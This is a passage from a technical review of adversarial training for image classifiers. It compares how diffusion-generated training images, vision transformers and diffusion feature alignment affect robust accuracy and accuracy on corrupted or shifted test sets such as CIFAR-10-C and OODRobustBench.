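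Their best network, a WRN-94-16, was trained on 300 million different generated images, with one original image for every seven generated ones in each batch. It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues' network trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43% robust accuracy. Original images in the training batches now matter much less, although the generator still depends on them.

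### The predicted ceiling and the images people misread

If N and M are unlimited, only E′ remains. For perfect images it is 0.48, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert to an accuracy of about 90% under attack. Matching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times the computation used for their best network. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time.

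This extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that treats image quality differently. The two formulas give nearly the same minimum loss for images with an FID of 1.76 (0.56 and 0.55) but differ more for perfect images (0.48 and 0.52), so the estimated benefit of better generators depends on the formula. All the runs used WideResNets, and another architecture could have a different limit.

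To find out whether people could classify more than 90% of attacked images correctly, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the unattacked originals. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images. If they classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

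An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images no longer clearly showed their class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, because the attack had added a recognisable object of that class to the image. Excluding the 727 images would raise the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the raters' accuracy to 96.46%.

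The human score came from only three raters, all on the research team, and AutoAttack's changes to the images targeted one particular network, so the agreement between that score and the predicted ceiling could be partly a coincidence. Even so, some of the remaining errors at 8/255 clearly come from images that no longer match their labels.

Preliminary tests by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training can produce such images too. The network then has to learn to label a picture as a horse even though it looks like something else. This could lower clean accuracy no matter how many generated images are available. It might also help explain why Kireev and colleagues got the best results on corrupted images at much smaller radii, but the experiments on invalid images test neither idea.

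### Vision transformers

The next increase came from switching to vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into small square patches, turns each into a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list using information from all the others. A WideResNet combines only neighbouring pixels in each layer. That restriction helps when data are scarce, so transformers had done worse than WideResNets on small datasets.

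In 2025, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, supplied the missing data with 50 million EDM-generated images from Wang and colleagues, and used most of Wang and colleagues' settings. The smaller network, ViT-B/2, has 85 million weights and uses patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The larger one, ViT-L/2, has 302 million.

| CIFAR-10 network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
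|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WRN-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ViT-B/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 50 million | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

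(Wu and colleagues print 74.94% for the last network in one place.)

On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16. The gain in clean accuracy was about five times the gain in robust accuracy.

Part of the gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from a lower β in TRADES. Wu and colleagues used β = 3, while Wang and colleagues used β = 5. At β = 5, the ViT-B/2 reached 93.39% clean and 70.98% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs, only slightly better than the WRN-70-16. With this many generated images, lowering β to 2 raised the transformer's clean accuracy to 95.21% without reducing its robust accuracy, which was 71.22%.

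Generated images help the transformer far more than they helped WideResNets. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 networks for 1,000 epochs with different original-to-generated ratios and tested them with a 40-step PGD attack. With original images only, the network reached 77.16% clean and 56.85% robust accuracy. The best ratio was 0.1, which gave 94.40% clean and 73.77% robust accuracy, and training on generated images alone was almost as good (94.41% and 73.56%). They tested each network at the end of training rather than at its best epoch, so robust overfitting probably lowered the result of the network trained only on original images.

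A standard ViT-B/2 would probably also gain clean accuracy from the generated images, so the 17-point gain doesn't mean an equal fall in the corruption penalty. But the ViT-L/2 reaches 95.76% clean accuracy, and even a perfect standard network would be only 4.24 points higher, so lost clean accuracy can add at most 4.24 points to its penalty on CIFAR-10-C.

### Aligning the classifier with the diffusion model

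All these networks use the diffusion model only for its images, but Huang and colleagues also use its internal features. To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to represent what the picture shows. Huang and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on these representations withstands very small attacks better than a standard network does, and that attacks on it contain less high-frequency change. At the larger attack size of 8/255, however, it is not competitive with adversarially trained networks, so the features can't replace adversarial training.

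Their method, diffusion representation alignment (DRA), adds a few steps to each round of training:

1. Add a little noise to the training image x and pass it, with its class, to the diffusion model, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Take the output of the model's innermost layers and average it over all positions in the image. This gives a list of numbers h.
3. Compute the attacked image x̂ as usual and take the classifier's features f(x̂), the numbers from which its last layer predicts the class.
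4. Pass f(x̂) through a small extra network g, which converts it to the same format as h, and compare the two.

The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the lists:

L_DRA = −cos( g(f(x̂)), h )

The total loss is the TRADES loss plus λ · L_DRA, with λ = 1.2. The added term is smallest when both lists point in the same direction, so it pulls the classifier's features for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the original. Neither the diffusion model nor g is needed after training, so the classifier runs as fast as before. Training on CIFAR takes about 4% longer.

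The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 without and with alignment. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, although all the networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | Robust (ℓ∞ 8/255) | Robust (ℓ2 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 200 | 84.62 / 89.18 | 55.27 / 57.71 | 62.28 / 66.10 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12 / 92.32 | 63.35 / 64.09 | 66.70 / 69.19 |
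| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44 / 93.17 | 67.31 / 67.86 | 70.25 / 71.77 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 92.21 / 93.26 | 66.41 / 67.68 | 70.08 / 72.52 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35 / 95.13 | 71.31 / 72.03 | 72.00 / 73.68 |

Alignment improved every result, with larger gains against the unseen ℓ2 attack than against the ℓ∞ attack used in training. It raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points without generated images but by only 0.7 to 1.2 points with them. Generated images and alignment seem to provide partly the same information, which makes sense because both come from a diffusion model. Longer training is an alternative to alignment for the last network. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2 trained for 6,000 epochs has slightly higher robust accuracy (72.52%) and slightly lower clean accuracy (94.92%).

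The benefit of alignment depends on the diffusion model's training task. Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on noisy images, using the same architecture as the first half of the diffusion model, and aligned a WRN-28-10 with the classifier's features instead of the diffusion model's. Robust accuracy was 62.62%, lower than the 63.35% without alignment. On ImageNet, they tried features from CLIP and two other widely used pretrained vision models, and training collapsed within a few epochs each time.

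### The leaderboards

As of April 2026, RobustBench ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each of the top ten entries was trained on at least 20 million generated images or builds on a network that was. Two of them combine such a network with an ordinary ResNet-152, which raises clean accuracy to just over 95% but lowers robust accuracy to between 68% and 70%. The best entry trained without generated or extra real images ranks 38th, with 58.09% robust accuracy, 15.6 points below the leader. Differences in architecture and training length account for part of that gap.

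A modified version of the WRN-94-16 is in second place. It has the highest AutoAttack score in the table, 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the modification lowers this to 73.10%. The ranking doesn't include the transformers from Wu and colleagues or Huang and colleagues, so its top result is 1.3 points below the best published one.

On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained with 50 million generated images, still ranks first on RobustBench. A modified version of the same network ranks second.

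### ImageNet with and without generated images

The method had worked less well on ImageNet in 2021, when five million generated images added less than a point of robust accuracy after 200 epochs. Huang and colleagues tried again with four million images from a newer diffusion model, LightningDiT. They trained the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the transformer ViT-B/16 with an attack limit of 4/255. In the main experiment, both classifiers started from weights pretrained with DINOv3, a method that learns features from a very large collection of unlabelled images.

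The accuracies below are averages over three runs, in per cent:

| Network | Alignment | Generated images | Clean | Robust (ℓ∞ 4/255) | Robust (ℓ2 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | no | none | 71.91 | 49.40 | 40.01 |
| | no | 4 million | 74.40 | 54.34 | 43.54 |
| | yes | none | 74.53 | 51.77 | 44.65 |
| | yes | 4 million | 76.30 | 56.42 | 47.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | no | none | 73.75 | 51.62 | 53.26 |
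| | no | 4 million | 74.67 | 54.88 | 50.75 |
| | yes | none | 76.23 | 52.95 | 55.41 |
| | yes | 4 million | 76.86 | 55.53 | 55.81 |

Without alignment, generated images raised robust accuracy by 4.9 points and clean accuracy by 2.5 points for ConvNeXt-B, and by 3.3 and 0.9 points for ViT-B/16. Alignment alone improved clean accuracy at least as much as the generated images did, but improved robust accuracy less. The extra clean accuracy may matter more than the extra robust accuracy to someone who mainly wants good results on foggy or blurred pictures.

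The last column is the closest these experiments come to testing unfamiliar alterations. An attack with an ℓ2 limit of 2.0 makes a small total change, since changing every value of a 224 by 224 pixel image by 4/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 6.1. But the attack can concentrate the change in a few values, for example by changing 16 of them by half the brightness range, and training at 4/255 doesn't prepare a network for such large changes to individual values.

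Generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under this attack by 3.5 points but lowered ViT-B/16's by 2.5, from 53.26% to 50.75%. The drop is probably real, since it is about four times its standard error (the standard deviations were 0.23 and 1.03 over three runs). With alignment, generated images no longer lowered accuracy, which was 55.41% without them and 55.81% with them.

Results on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 has 3.4 points more robust accuracy than their WRN-28-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, but 0.5 points less under the ℓ2 attack (69.78% against 70.25%), although it trained on more generated images. A better score on the attack used in training is therefore weak evidence of robustness to other alterations, especially fog, which differs from that attack much more than an ℓ2 attack does.

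More data doesn't always have this side effect. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, scaled up both network and dataset and substantially improved on the best earlier ImageNet results under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, after training against ℓ∞ attacks only. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the EDM experiments.)

### What the pretrained start hides

Both networks in each of Huang and colleagues' ImageNet comparisons started from the same DINOv3 weights, so pretraining cannot explain the difference between them. But those weights had already been trained on far more real images than ImageNet contains, so the experiment measures only what four million generated images add to that pretraining. Without pretraining, the gain might be larger because the network would have more left to learn, or smaller if the network needs good features to make use of the generated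 images.

Huang and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch only to test alignment. It reached 70.69% clean and 48.06% robust accuracy without alignment, and 73.77% and 50.24% with it. The pretrained ViT-B/16 they list for comparison used generated images and reached 74.67% and 54.88%. If the network trained from scratch also used those images, as seems likely, pretraining added 6.8 points of robust accuracy, about twice as much as the generated images did.

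The same difficulty would affect a test of these networks on ImageNet-C. Pretraining on a large and varied collection may well make a network better at recognising objects in fog or poor light, whether or not it later trains on generated images. A high score would therefore be little evidence about the effect of generated images unless it were compared with the score of a network that had the same pretraining but did not train on them.

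### Fewer feature dimensions

Huang and colleagues also examined how generated images change a classifier's features. They used principal component analysis to rank the directions in the feature space by how much the features vary along them. They then kept only the first K directions and let the last layer classify the result. The smallest K that preserves 99% of the original clean accuracy indicates how many dimensions the network needs to tell the classes apart. They also recorded the K that gives the highest robust accuracy.

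| WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | K for 99% of clean accuracy | K for highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 14 | 9 |
| No generated images, with alignment | 42 | 22 |
| Generated images | 11 | 11 |
| Generated images, with alignment | 15 | 23 |

With generated images, the class information fits into 11 dimensions instead of 14. That is close to a natural minimum, because the average features of ten classes can differ in at most nine dimensions. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also question whether image quality is the main reason generated images help.

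Robust accuracy first rises with K and then falls, which suggests that attacks especially exploit the less important directions. In the network trained without generated images, directions 10 to 14 help on clean images but hurt under attack. With generated images, both values of K are 11, so this conflict seems to disappear. That would fit the higher clean and robust accuracy, but a difference of three dimensions between individual networks is small.

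Using fewer dimensions could make the network either more or less robust to corrupted images. There are fewer directions in which fog could push an image into the wrong class, but the network also has less other information to use when fog hides the features it relies on most.

Huang and colleagues also computed how sensitive the loss is to changes at each spatial frequency. Alignment reduced this sensitivity most at low frequencies, where most of it lies in an adversarially trained network. Fog and low contrast mainly change low frequencies, so alignment might recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on them. They report no results on CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C or any other corruption benchmark, either for aligned networks or for networks that only use generated images.

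## How models trained with generated images score on CIFAR-10-C and other shifts

The researchers who used generated images to set records for accuracy under adversarial attack did not test their networks on fog or blur, but they released many of the networks, and others have since tested them. These networks are more accurate on altered images than comparable ones trained adversarially on the original dataset alone. The gain is about what their higher accuracy on unaltered images would predict, so there is little sign that generated images also make a network less sensitive to changed conditions.

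No published experiment seems to report CIFAR-10-C accuracy for two adversarially trained networks that differ only in generated data. Siedel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had extensively studied how generated data affects corruption robustness. In the closest comparisons, the networks also differ in other ways, and the scores mix corruptions with other kinds of change.

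### Two surveys of released networks

Croce and colleagues made the first comparison, using the networks they had collected for their leaderboard. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and two other test sets: CIFAR-10.1, which has new images of the same ten classes, and CINIC-10, which includes ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on all three. Adversarially trained networks, especially those trained against ℓ2 attacks, also tended to do much better on CIFAR-10-C than a standard network.

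This correlation can't isolate the effect of generated images. Higher robust accuracy often came with higher clean accuracy, as Croce and colleagues note, and the networks also differed in size and training method. The results are plotted on a graph, without a printed score for each network.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 networks in *OODRobustBench*. Of these, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks of 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet. They note on the OODRobustBench website that the earlier analysis covered only 39 networks, all ResNets or WideResNets.

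For CIFAR-10, they used the 15 standard corruptions at five severities and four "natural" test sets:

- CIFAR-10.1, with 2,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images
- CIFAR-10.2, with another 2,000 test images from that collection
- the part of CINIC-10 that comes from ImageNet
- CIFAR-10-R, which Li and colleagues made from artistic renditions of objects, and which covers eight of the ten classes

They combined the results into one number, the shifted accuracy S:

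S = (C + N) / 2

C is the corrupted accuracy and N is the mean accuracy on the four natural sets. Each corruption type therefore counts for one thirtieth of S and each natural set for one eighth. A ten-point gain on fog would raise S by 0.33 points, while the same gain on CIFAR-10-R would raise it by 1.25.

Li and colleagues also attacked the shifted images, at the limit used in training, and averaged the resulting robust accuracy in the same way. S measures how often a network recognises a foggy picture. Shifted robust accuracy measures how often it still does so after an attacker has altered the picture, so it matters only if someone is attacking the system.

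Testing one network required 80 rounds of attacks. AutoAttack was too slow for this, so Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On the leaderboard's public models, MM5's results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average, so the robust accuracies Li and colleagues report differ slightly from those in the original papers.

### Scores with and without an attacker

The table gives Li and colleagues' results in per cent for networks with known training images. The shift drop is A − S. Some published values have only one decimal place.

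| Network | Extra training images | A | S | Shift drop | Robust accuracy | Shifted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained at ℓ∞ 8/255** | | | | | | |
| WRN-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | none | 85.29 | 66.98 | 18.31 | 57.24 | 35.90 |
| WRN-28-10 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 1 million DDPM | 87.33 | 69.35 | 17.98 | 60.88 | 38.54 |
| WRN-70-16 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 1 million DDPM | 88.54 | 70.62 | 17.92 | 64.33 | 41.01 |
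| WRN-106-16 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 1 million DDPM | 88.50 | 70.65 | 17.85 | 64.82 | 41.43 |
| ResNet-152 (Sehwag and colleagues) | DDPM | 87.2 | 69.2 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 40.7 |
| WRN-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | 100 million DDPM | 88.74 | 70.68 | 18.06 | 66.24 | 42.76 |
| WRN-28-10 (Wang and colleagues) | 20 million EDM | 92.4 | 75.0 | 17.4 | 67.3 | 42.3 |
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 50 million EDM | 93.2 | 76.0 | 17.2 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
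| WRN-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | real | 91.10 | 73.24 | 17.86 | 66.03 | 42.58 |
| WRN-70-16 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | real | 92.2 | 74.8 | 17.4 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| **Trained at ℓ2 0.5** | | | | | | |
| WRN-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | none | 90.89 | 74.71 | 16.18 | 74.51 | 52.20 |
| WRN-70-16 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | DDPM | 92.41 | 75.95 | 16.46 | 80.42 | 56.82 |
| WRN-28-10 (Wang and colleagues) | EDM | 95.16 | 79.28 | 15.88 | 83.69 | 59.39 |
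| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | EDM | 95.54 | 80.04 | 15.50 | 84.97 | 60.83 |
| WRN-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | real | 94.74 | 78.78 | 15.96 | 80.56 | 56.18 |
| WRN-70-16 (Rebuffi and colleagues) | real | 95.74 | 79.90 | 15.84 | 82.36 | 57.94 |

Clean accuracy varies by eight points among the ten ℓ∞ networks, but the drop in accuracy from clean to shifted images varies by only about one point. A network that is more accurate on clean images is therefore more accurate on shifted ones by nearly the same amount.

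The source of the extra images seems to matter little when clean accuracy is equal. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained with EDM images, and Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16, trained with real ones, differ by 0.2 points in both clean accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, despite their very different sizes.

Robust accuracy, however, falls by 21 points on shifted images for the network trained without extra images, and by 26 points for Wang and colleagues' best ℓ∞ network. Li and colleagues found that, across their whole collection, networks with higher robust accuracy on ordinary images lose more of it under a shift.

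### The nearest thing to matched pairs

The next table gives the differences in score, in points, between pairs of WRN-70-16 networks. None is a true matched pair, so the last column lists the other ways the two networks differ.

| Change in extra images | A | S | Shift drop | Robust accuracy | Shifted robust accuracy | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None → 100 million DDPM (ℓ∞) | +3.45 | +3.70 | −0.25 | +9.00 | +6.86 | longer training |
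| None → DDPM (ℓ2) | +1.52 | +1.24 | +0.28 | +5.91 | +4.62 | training recipe, probably CutMix |
| None → real (ℓ∞) | +5.81 | +6.26 | −0.45 | +8.79 | +6.68 | possibly training settings |
| DDPM → EDM (ℓ∞) | +4.5 | +5.4 | −0.9 | +4.5 | +1.7 | labels, number of images |
| DDPM → EDM (ℓ2) | +3.13 | +4.09 | −0.96 | +4.55 | +4.01 | labels, probably number of images |

The first row is the best available evidence on the effect of adding generated images. Shifted accuracy rose by 3.7 points, and the shift drop hardly changed. The longer training probably wouldn't have done much for the network without generated images, because of robust overfitting.

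In the ℓ2 comparison, the shift drop grew by 0.28 points instead of shrinking by 0.25. Each comparison uses single networks, and nobody has published how much the shift drop varies between training runs, so both changes could be chance. Together, the two changes suggest that adding DDPM images has little or no effect on the shift drop.

Replacing DDPM images with EDM images reduced the drop by almost a point in both threat models, which is harder to dismiss. But the EDM images also had more accurate labels, and the ℓ∞ network trained with real images and CutMix has nearly as small a drop. The smaller drops may be explained by clean accuracy above 92%, however the network reached it.

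### Do the gains exceed what clean accuracy predicts?

Li and colleagues answered this with Taori and colleagues' effective robustness, the height of a network above a line fitted to many others. They fitted one line to clean and shifted accuracy and another to ordinary and shifted robust accuracy. Their published values for individual networks imply these lines for ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10:

predicted S ≈ 67.5 + 0.935 · (A − 85.3)

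predicted shifted robust accuracy ≈ 35.6 + 0.713 · (R − 57.2)

where R is ordinary robust accuracy. An extra point of clean accuracy therefore goes with 0.94 points of shifted accuracy, while an extra point of robust accuracy is worth only 0.71 points on shifted images. At R = 100, the second line gives 66%, which Li and colleagues call the upper limit for existing methods.

With 100 million DDPM images, S rose by 3.70 points. The line predicts 0.935 × 3.45 = 3.22 of those points from higher clean accuracy, which leaves 0.48. Shifted robust accuracy rose by 6.86 points, of which 6.42 were predictable and 0.44 were not. About nine tenths of both gains would therefore be expected from any method with the same effect on ordinary images.

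Real images did slightly better than DDPM images relative to clean accuracy. They moved the network from 0.56 points below the first line to 0.26 above it, while DDPM images moved it to 0.08 below. Part of this advantage may arise because the real training images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same source as the CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 test images.

Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 is about a point above the line for accuracy but 0.8 points below the line for robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 4.5 points higher than that of Gowal and colleagues' best DDPM network on ordinary images, but only 1.7 points higher on shifted ones. Better generated images therefore improved accuracy on shifted images more than robust accuracy on them, at least with ℓ∞ training. With ℓ2 training, the two gains were almost equal.

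Ordinary augmentation can raise shifted accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts, and by more than generated images do. TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen simple change, such as a rotation or a colour adjustment, to each training image. Li and colleagues compared two adversarially trained WRN-34-10s, one with TrivialAugment and one with random crops. The TrivialAugment network's clean accuracy was only 0.46 points higher, but its shifted accuracy was 1.74 points higher. It scored 0.73 points above the line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, while the random-crop network scored 0.58 points below it. This 1.31-point difference is nearly three times the unpredicted gain from 100 million generated images.

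The benefit depends on the network, though. In a vision transformer, TrivialAugment also improved effective robustness, but it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on clean images and 1.9 points on shifted ones. Some of its colour changes probably also resemble the test corruptions, which would make gains on those corruptions easier to achieve.

Generated images improved accuracy under unfamiliar attacks by about as much as the rise in robust accuracy predicts. Li and colleagues tested six such attacks on ordinary images, including one that changes colours and one that bends the image slightly. Mean accuracy under these attacks rose from 29.4% without extra data to 33.7% with DDPM images. Both results were about two points below what the fitted line predicts from robust accuracy.

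The tables don't include the networks of 2024 to 2026. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of 75.4% for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which has 93.68% clean accuracy, and 77.3% for Wu and colleagues' largest transformer, which has 95.76%. The transformer might do better, because a ViT-B trained with random crops was 0.86 points above the line, while a WRN-34-10 was 0.58 points below it. Nobody seems to have published the measured shifted accuracy of either network.

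### What the average implies about CIFAR-10-C

Shifted accuracy doesn't determine corrupted accuracy, because half of it comes from the natural test sets. For the network trained with 100 million DDPM images,

(change in C) + (change in N) = 2 × 3.70 = 7.40 points

If N rose by 3.45 points, as much as clean accuracy did, then C rose by 3.95 and the corruption drop D shrank by half a point. If N rose by 4.5 points, then C rose by only 2.9 and D grew by about half a point. Both are plausible, so we can't tell from the published average whether generated images increased or decreased the accuracy this network loses to corruptions.

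Two other networks show how unevenly a gain can be divided. The WRN-70-16s that Gowal and colleagues and Rebuffi and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks with real images are 13th and 12th in the CIFAR-10-C ranking on RobustBench. Both C and S are therefore known for these networks, and N can be calculated as 2S − C:

| Network trained with real images, ℓ2 0.5 | A | S | C | D | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
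| Gowal and colleagues | 94.74 | 78.78 | 87.68 | 7.06 | 69.88 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 95.74 | 79.90 | 88.23 | 7.51 | 71.57 |

Rebuffi and colleagues' network is one point more accurate on clean images but only 0.55 points more accurate on corrupted ones. It therefore loses more accuracy under corruption, although it loses slightly less under distribution shift. Most of the accuracy lost under shift comes from the natural sets, where accuracy falls by about 24 or 25 points, compared with 7 or 8 for corruptions.

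These figures allow a rough estimate of CIFAR-10-C accuracy for one network trained with generated images, Wang and colleagues' ℓ2-trained WRN-70-16. Its clean and shifted accuracy are almost the same as those of Rebuffi and colleagues' network. If it also loses 24 to 25 points on the natural sets, its CIFAR-10-C accuracy is about 89%. Each point of error in the assumed loss changes the estimate by a point. The same calculation is riskier for the ℓ∞ networks because no comparable network has both scores.

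### Comparison with networks trained for corruptions

The networks ranked near the two real-data networks are much smaller and had no extra images. A WRN-18-2 from *A Winning Hand* (2021), trained with AugMix and then pruned to 5% of its weights, ranks 11th. Its accuracy is 94.87% on clean images and 88.32% on corrupted images, where it slightly outperforms both adversarially trained networks. The ResNet-18 that Kireev and colleagues trained with AugMix ranks 14th. According to Siedel and colleagues, the leading entries also rely only on augmentation by fixed rules.

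Li and colleagues tested two methods from this ranking on their own benchmark, which allows a direct comparison with networks trained on generated images:

| Network | A | S | Shift drop | Robust accuracy (ℓ∞ 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, built from AugMix-trained, pruned WRN-18-2s | 96.5 | 83.5 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18 trained with RLAT (Kireev and colleagues) | 94.7 | 80.3 | 14.4 | 0.1 |
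| WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million EDM images (Wang and colleagues) | 93.2 | 76.0 | 17.2 | 70.7 |

CARD-Deck, which ranked first for robustness to corruptions at the time, is 7.5 points more accurate on shifted images than the ℓ∞ network trained with 50 million generated images. Of that gap, 3.3 points come from higher accuracy on clean images and 4.2 from a smaller drop in accuracy under shift. The small RLAT network is 4.3 points more accurate than the ℓ∞ network on shifted images, but neither it nor CARD-Deck has useful robustness to attacks.

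This gap shows that a small network with good augmentation can be the better choice for someone who only needs accuracy under changed conditions. Robustness at 8/255 still comes with lower accuracy on shifted images, even when the training set includes tens of millions of generated images. The gap doesn't measure the corruption penalty P, because the networks differ in architecture, augmentation and training images.

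### Fog, contrast, noise and blur

Li and colleagues show accuracy on each corruption only in graphs. The separate numbers they do print are mostly drops in robust accuracy, averaged over all networks trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks:

| Shift | Mean drop in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-R | 38 |
| Contrast | 32 |
| Fog | 30 |
| Impulse noise | 12 |
| Gaussian noise | 9 |
| Shot noise | 8 |
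| Mean over all dataset shifts | 18 |

The order agrees with what Ford et al. and Kireev et al. found for accuracy without an attacker. These averages include networks trained with and without generated data, so we can't tell from them whether generated images changed the pattern. There are no separate averages for the blurs.

Clean accuracy is also a less reliable predictor for the corruptions that matter most here. For most shifts, the fitted line explained more than 90% of the variation in accuracy between networks. The fit was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and CIFAR-10-R, and it weakened further when Li and colleagues removed the worst networks. Clean accuracy therefore predicts accuracy in fog less well among the best networks, which include those trained with generated images, than the overall line suggests.

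Adversarial training made accuracy on noisy images easier to predict from clean accuracy. Clean accuracy explained about 80% of the variation in accuracy on Gaussian and shot noise among adversarially trained networks, but almost none among standard networks. Li and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training reducing the large, uneven drops in accuracy that noise causes in standard networks.

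One network trained with generated images, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's (2022) WRN-28-10, lost far more robust accuracy on noise than the others. Its robust accuracy fell by 43 points on impulse noise, 46 on Gaussian noise and 38 on shot noise. It was trained with HAT, a method that aims for a better balance between clean and robust accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-28-10, also trained with generated images, has the same robust accuracy on ordinary images (60.9%), but its shifted robust accuracy is 3.4 points higher.

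Nearly all of that difference comes from the three noise types, on which the HAT network lost 31, 37 and 30 more points than the average network. Each type counts for one thirtieth of the average, so together they lower it by 98/30 ≈ 3.3 points. Without an attacker, the HAT network's accuracy on shifted images was nearly normal, at 69.4% compared with 69.35% for Rebuffi and colleagues' network.

Generated images probably did not cause this failure. Three other networks trained with HAT did not fail this way, and one of them, a ResNet-18, was also trained with generated images. Networks trained with AutoAugment and another augmentation method failed in the same way, and Li and colleagues suspect the cause is an image alteration that only those two methods use. They suspect the HAT network failed because of something specific to its implementation or training run.

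### ImageNet

No one seems to have published accuracies on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch for networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with generated images. Li and colleagues' results for other networks give some idea of what to expect. Their shifted accuracy for ImageNet combines ImageNet-C with four datasets with natural shifts, including ImageNet-R, and it falls much further below clean accuracy than on CIFAR-10. For example, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B had 76.7% clean accuracy but only 43.1% shifted accuracy.

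Judging from their published values, each extra point of clean accuracy on ImageNet goes with about 1.0 point of shifted accuracy, and each extra point of robust accuracy with about 0.5 points of shifted robust accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, four million generated images raised a ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy by 2.5 points and its robust accuracy by 4.9. If that network follows the same trends, its shifted accuracy rose by about 2.5 points and its shifted robust accuracy by about 2.4. However, the network was pretrained on a huge image collection, which could put it well off those trends.

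For fog, the expected gain under attack is much smaller. Li and colleagues found that a ten-point increase in robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images corresponds to an increase of only about one point on foggy ones. At that rate, Huang and colleagues' 4.9-point gain would shrink to about half a point in fog.

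## Generated images without adversarial training

Whether generated images reduce the corruption penalty depends on how much the standard network and the adversarially trained network each gain from them. The standard network's gain is easier to measure because it requires no attacks. Siedel and colleagues measured it with the same million filtered EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released for adversarial training.

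The main network in these experiments is a WRN-28-4, a narrower version of the WRN-28-10. As in the adversarial experiments, adding generated images doesn't lengthen an epoch. Both networks in each pair below use flips, crops, label smoothing and weight averaging, so the pairs are matched. Arrows go from the network without generated images to the one with them, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

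| Dataset | Network | A | C | D | Accuracy on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-4 | 94.61 → 95.81 | 71.55 → 72.76 | 23.06 → 23.05 | 70.50 → 74.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-4 | 77.43 → 80.26 | 48.11 → 51.09 | 29.32 → 29.17 | 46.66 → 49.95 |
| | ResNeXt-29 | 77.52 → 81.18 | 46.29 → 52.18 | 31.23 → 29.00 | 46.04 → 49.85 |
| | DenseNet-201 | 75.88 → 79.12 | 48.15 → 51.62 | 27.73 → 27.50 | 45.32 → 47.71 |
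| TinyImageNet | WRN-28-4 | 61.95 → 73.37 | 24.67 → 33.43 | 37.28 → 39.94 | 31.03 → 39.88 |
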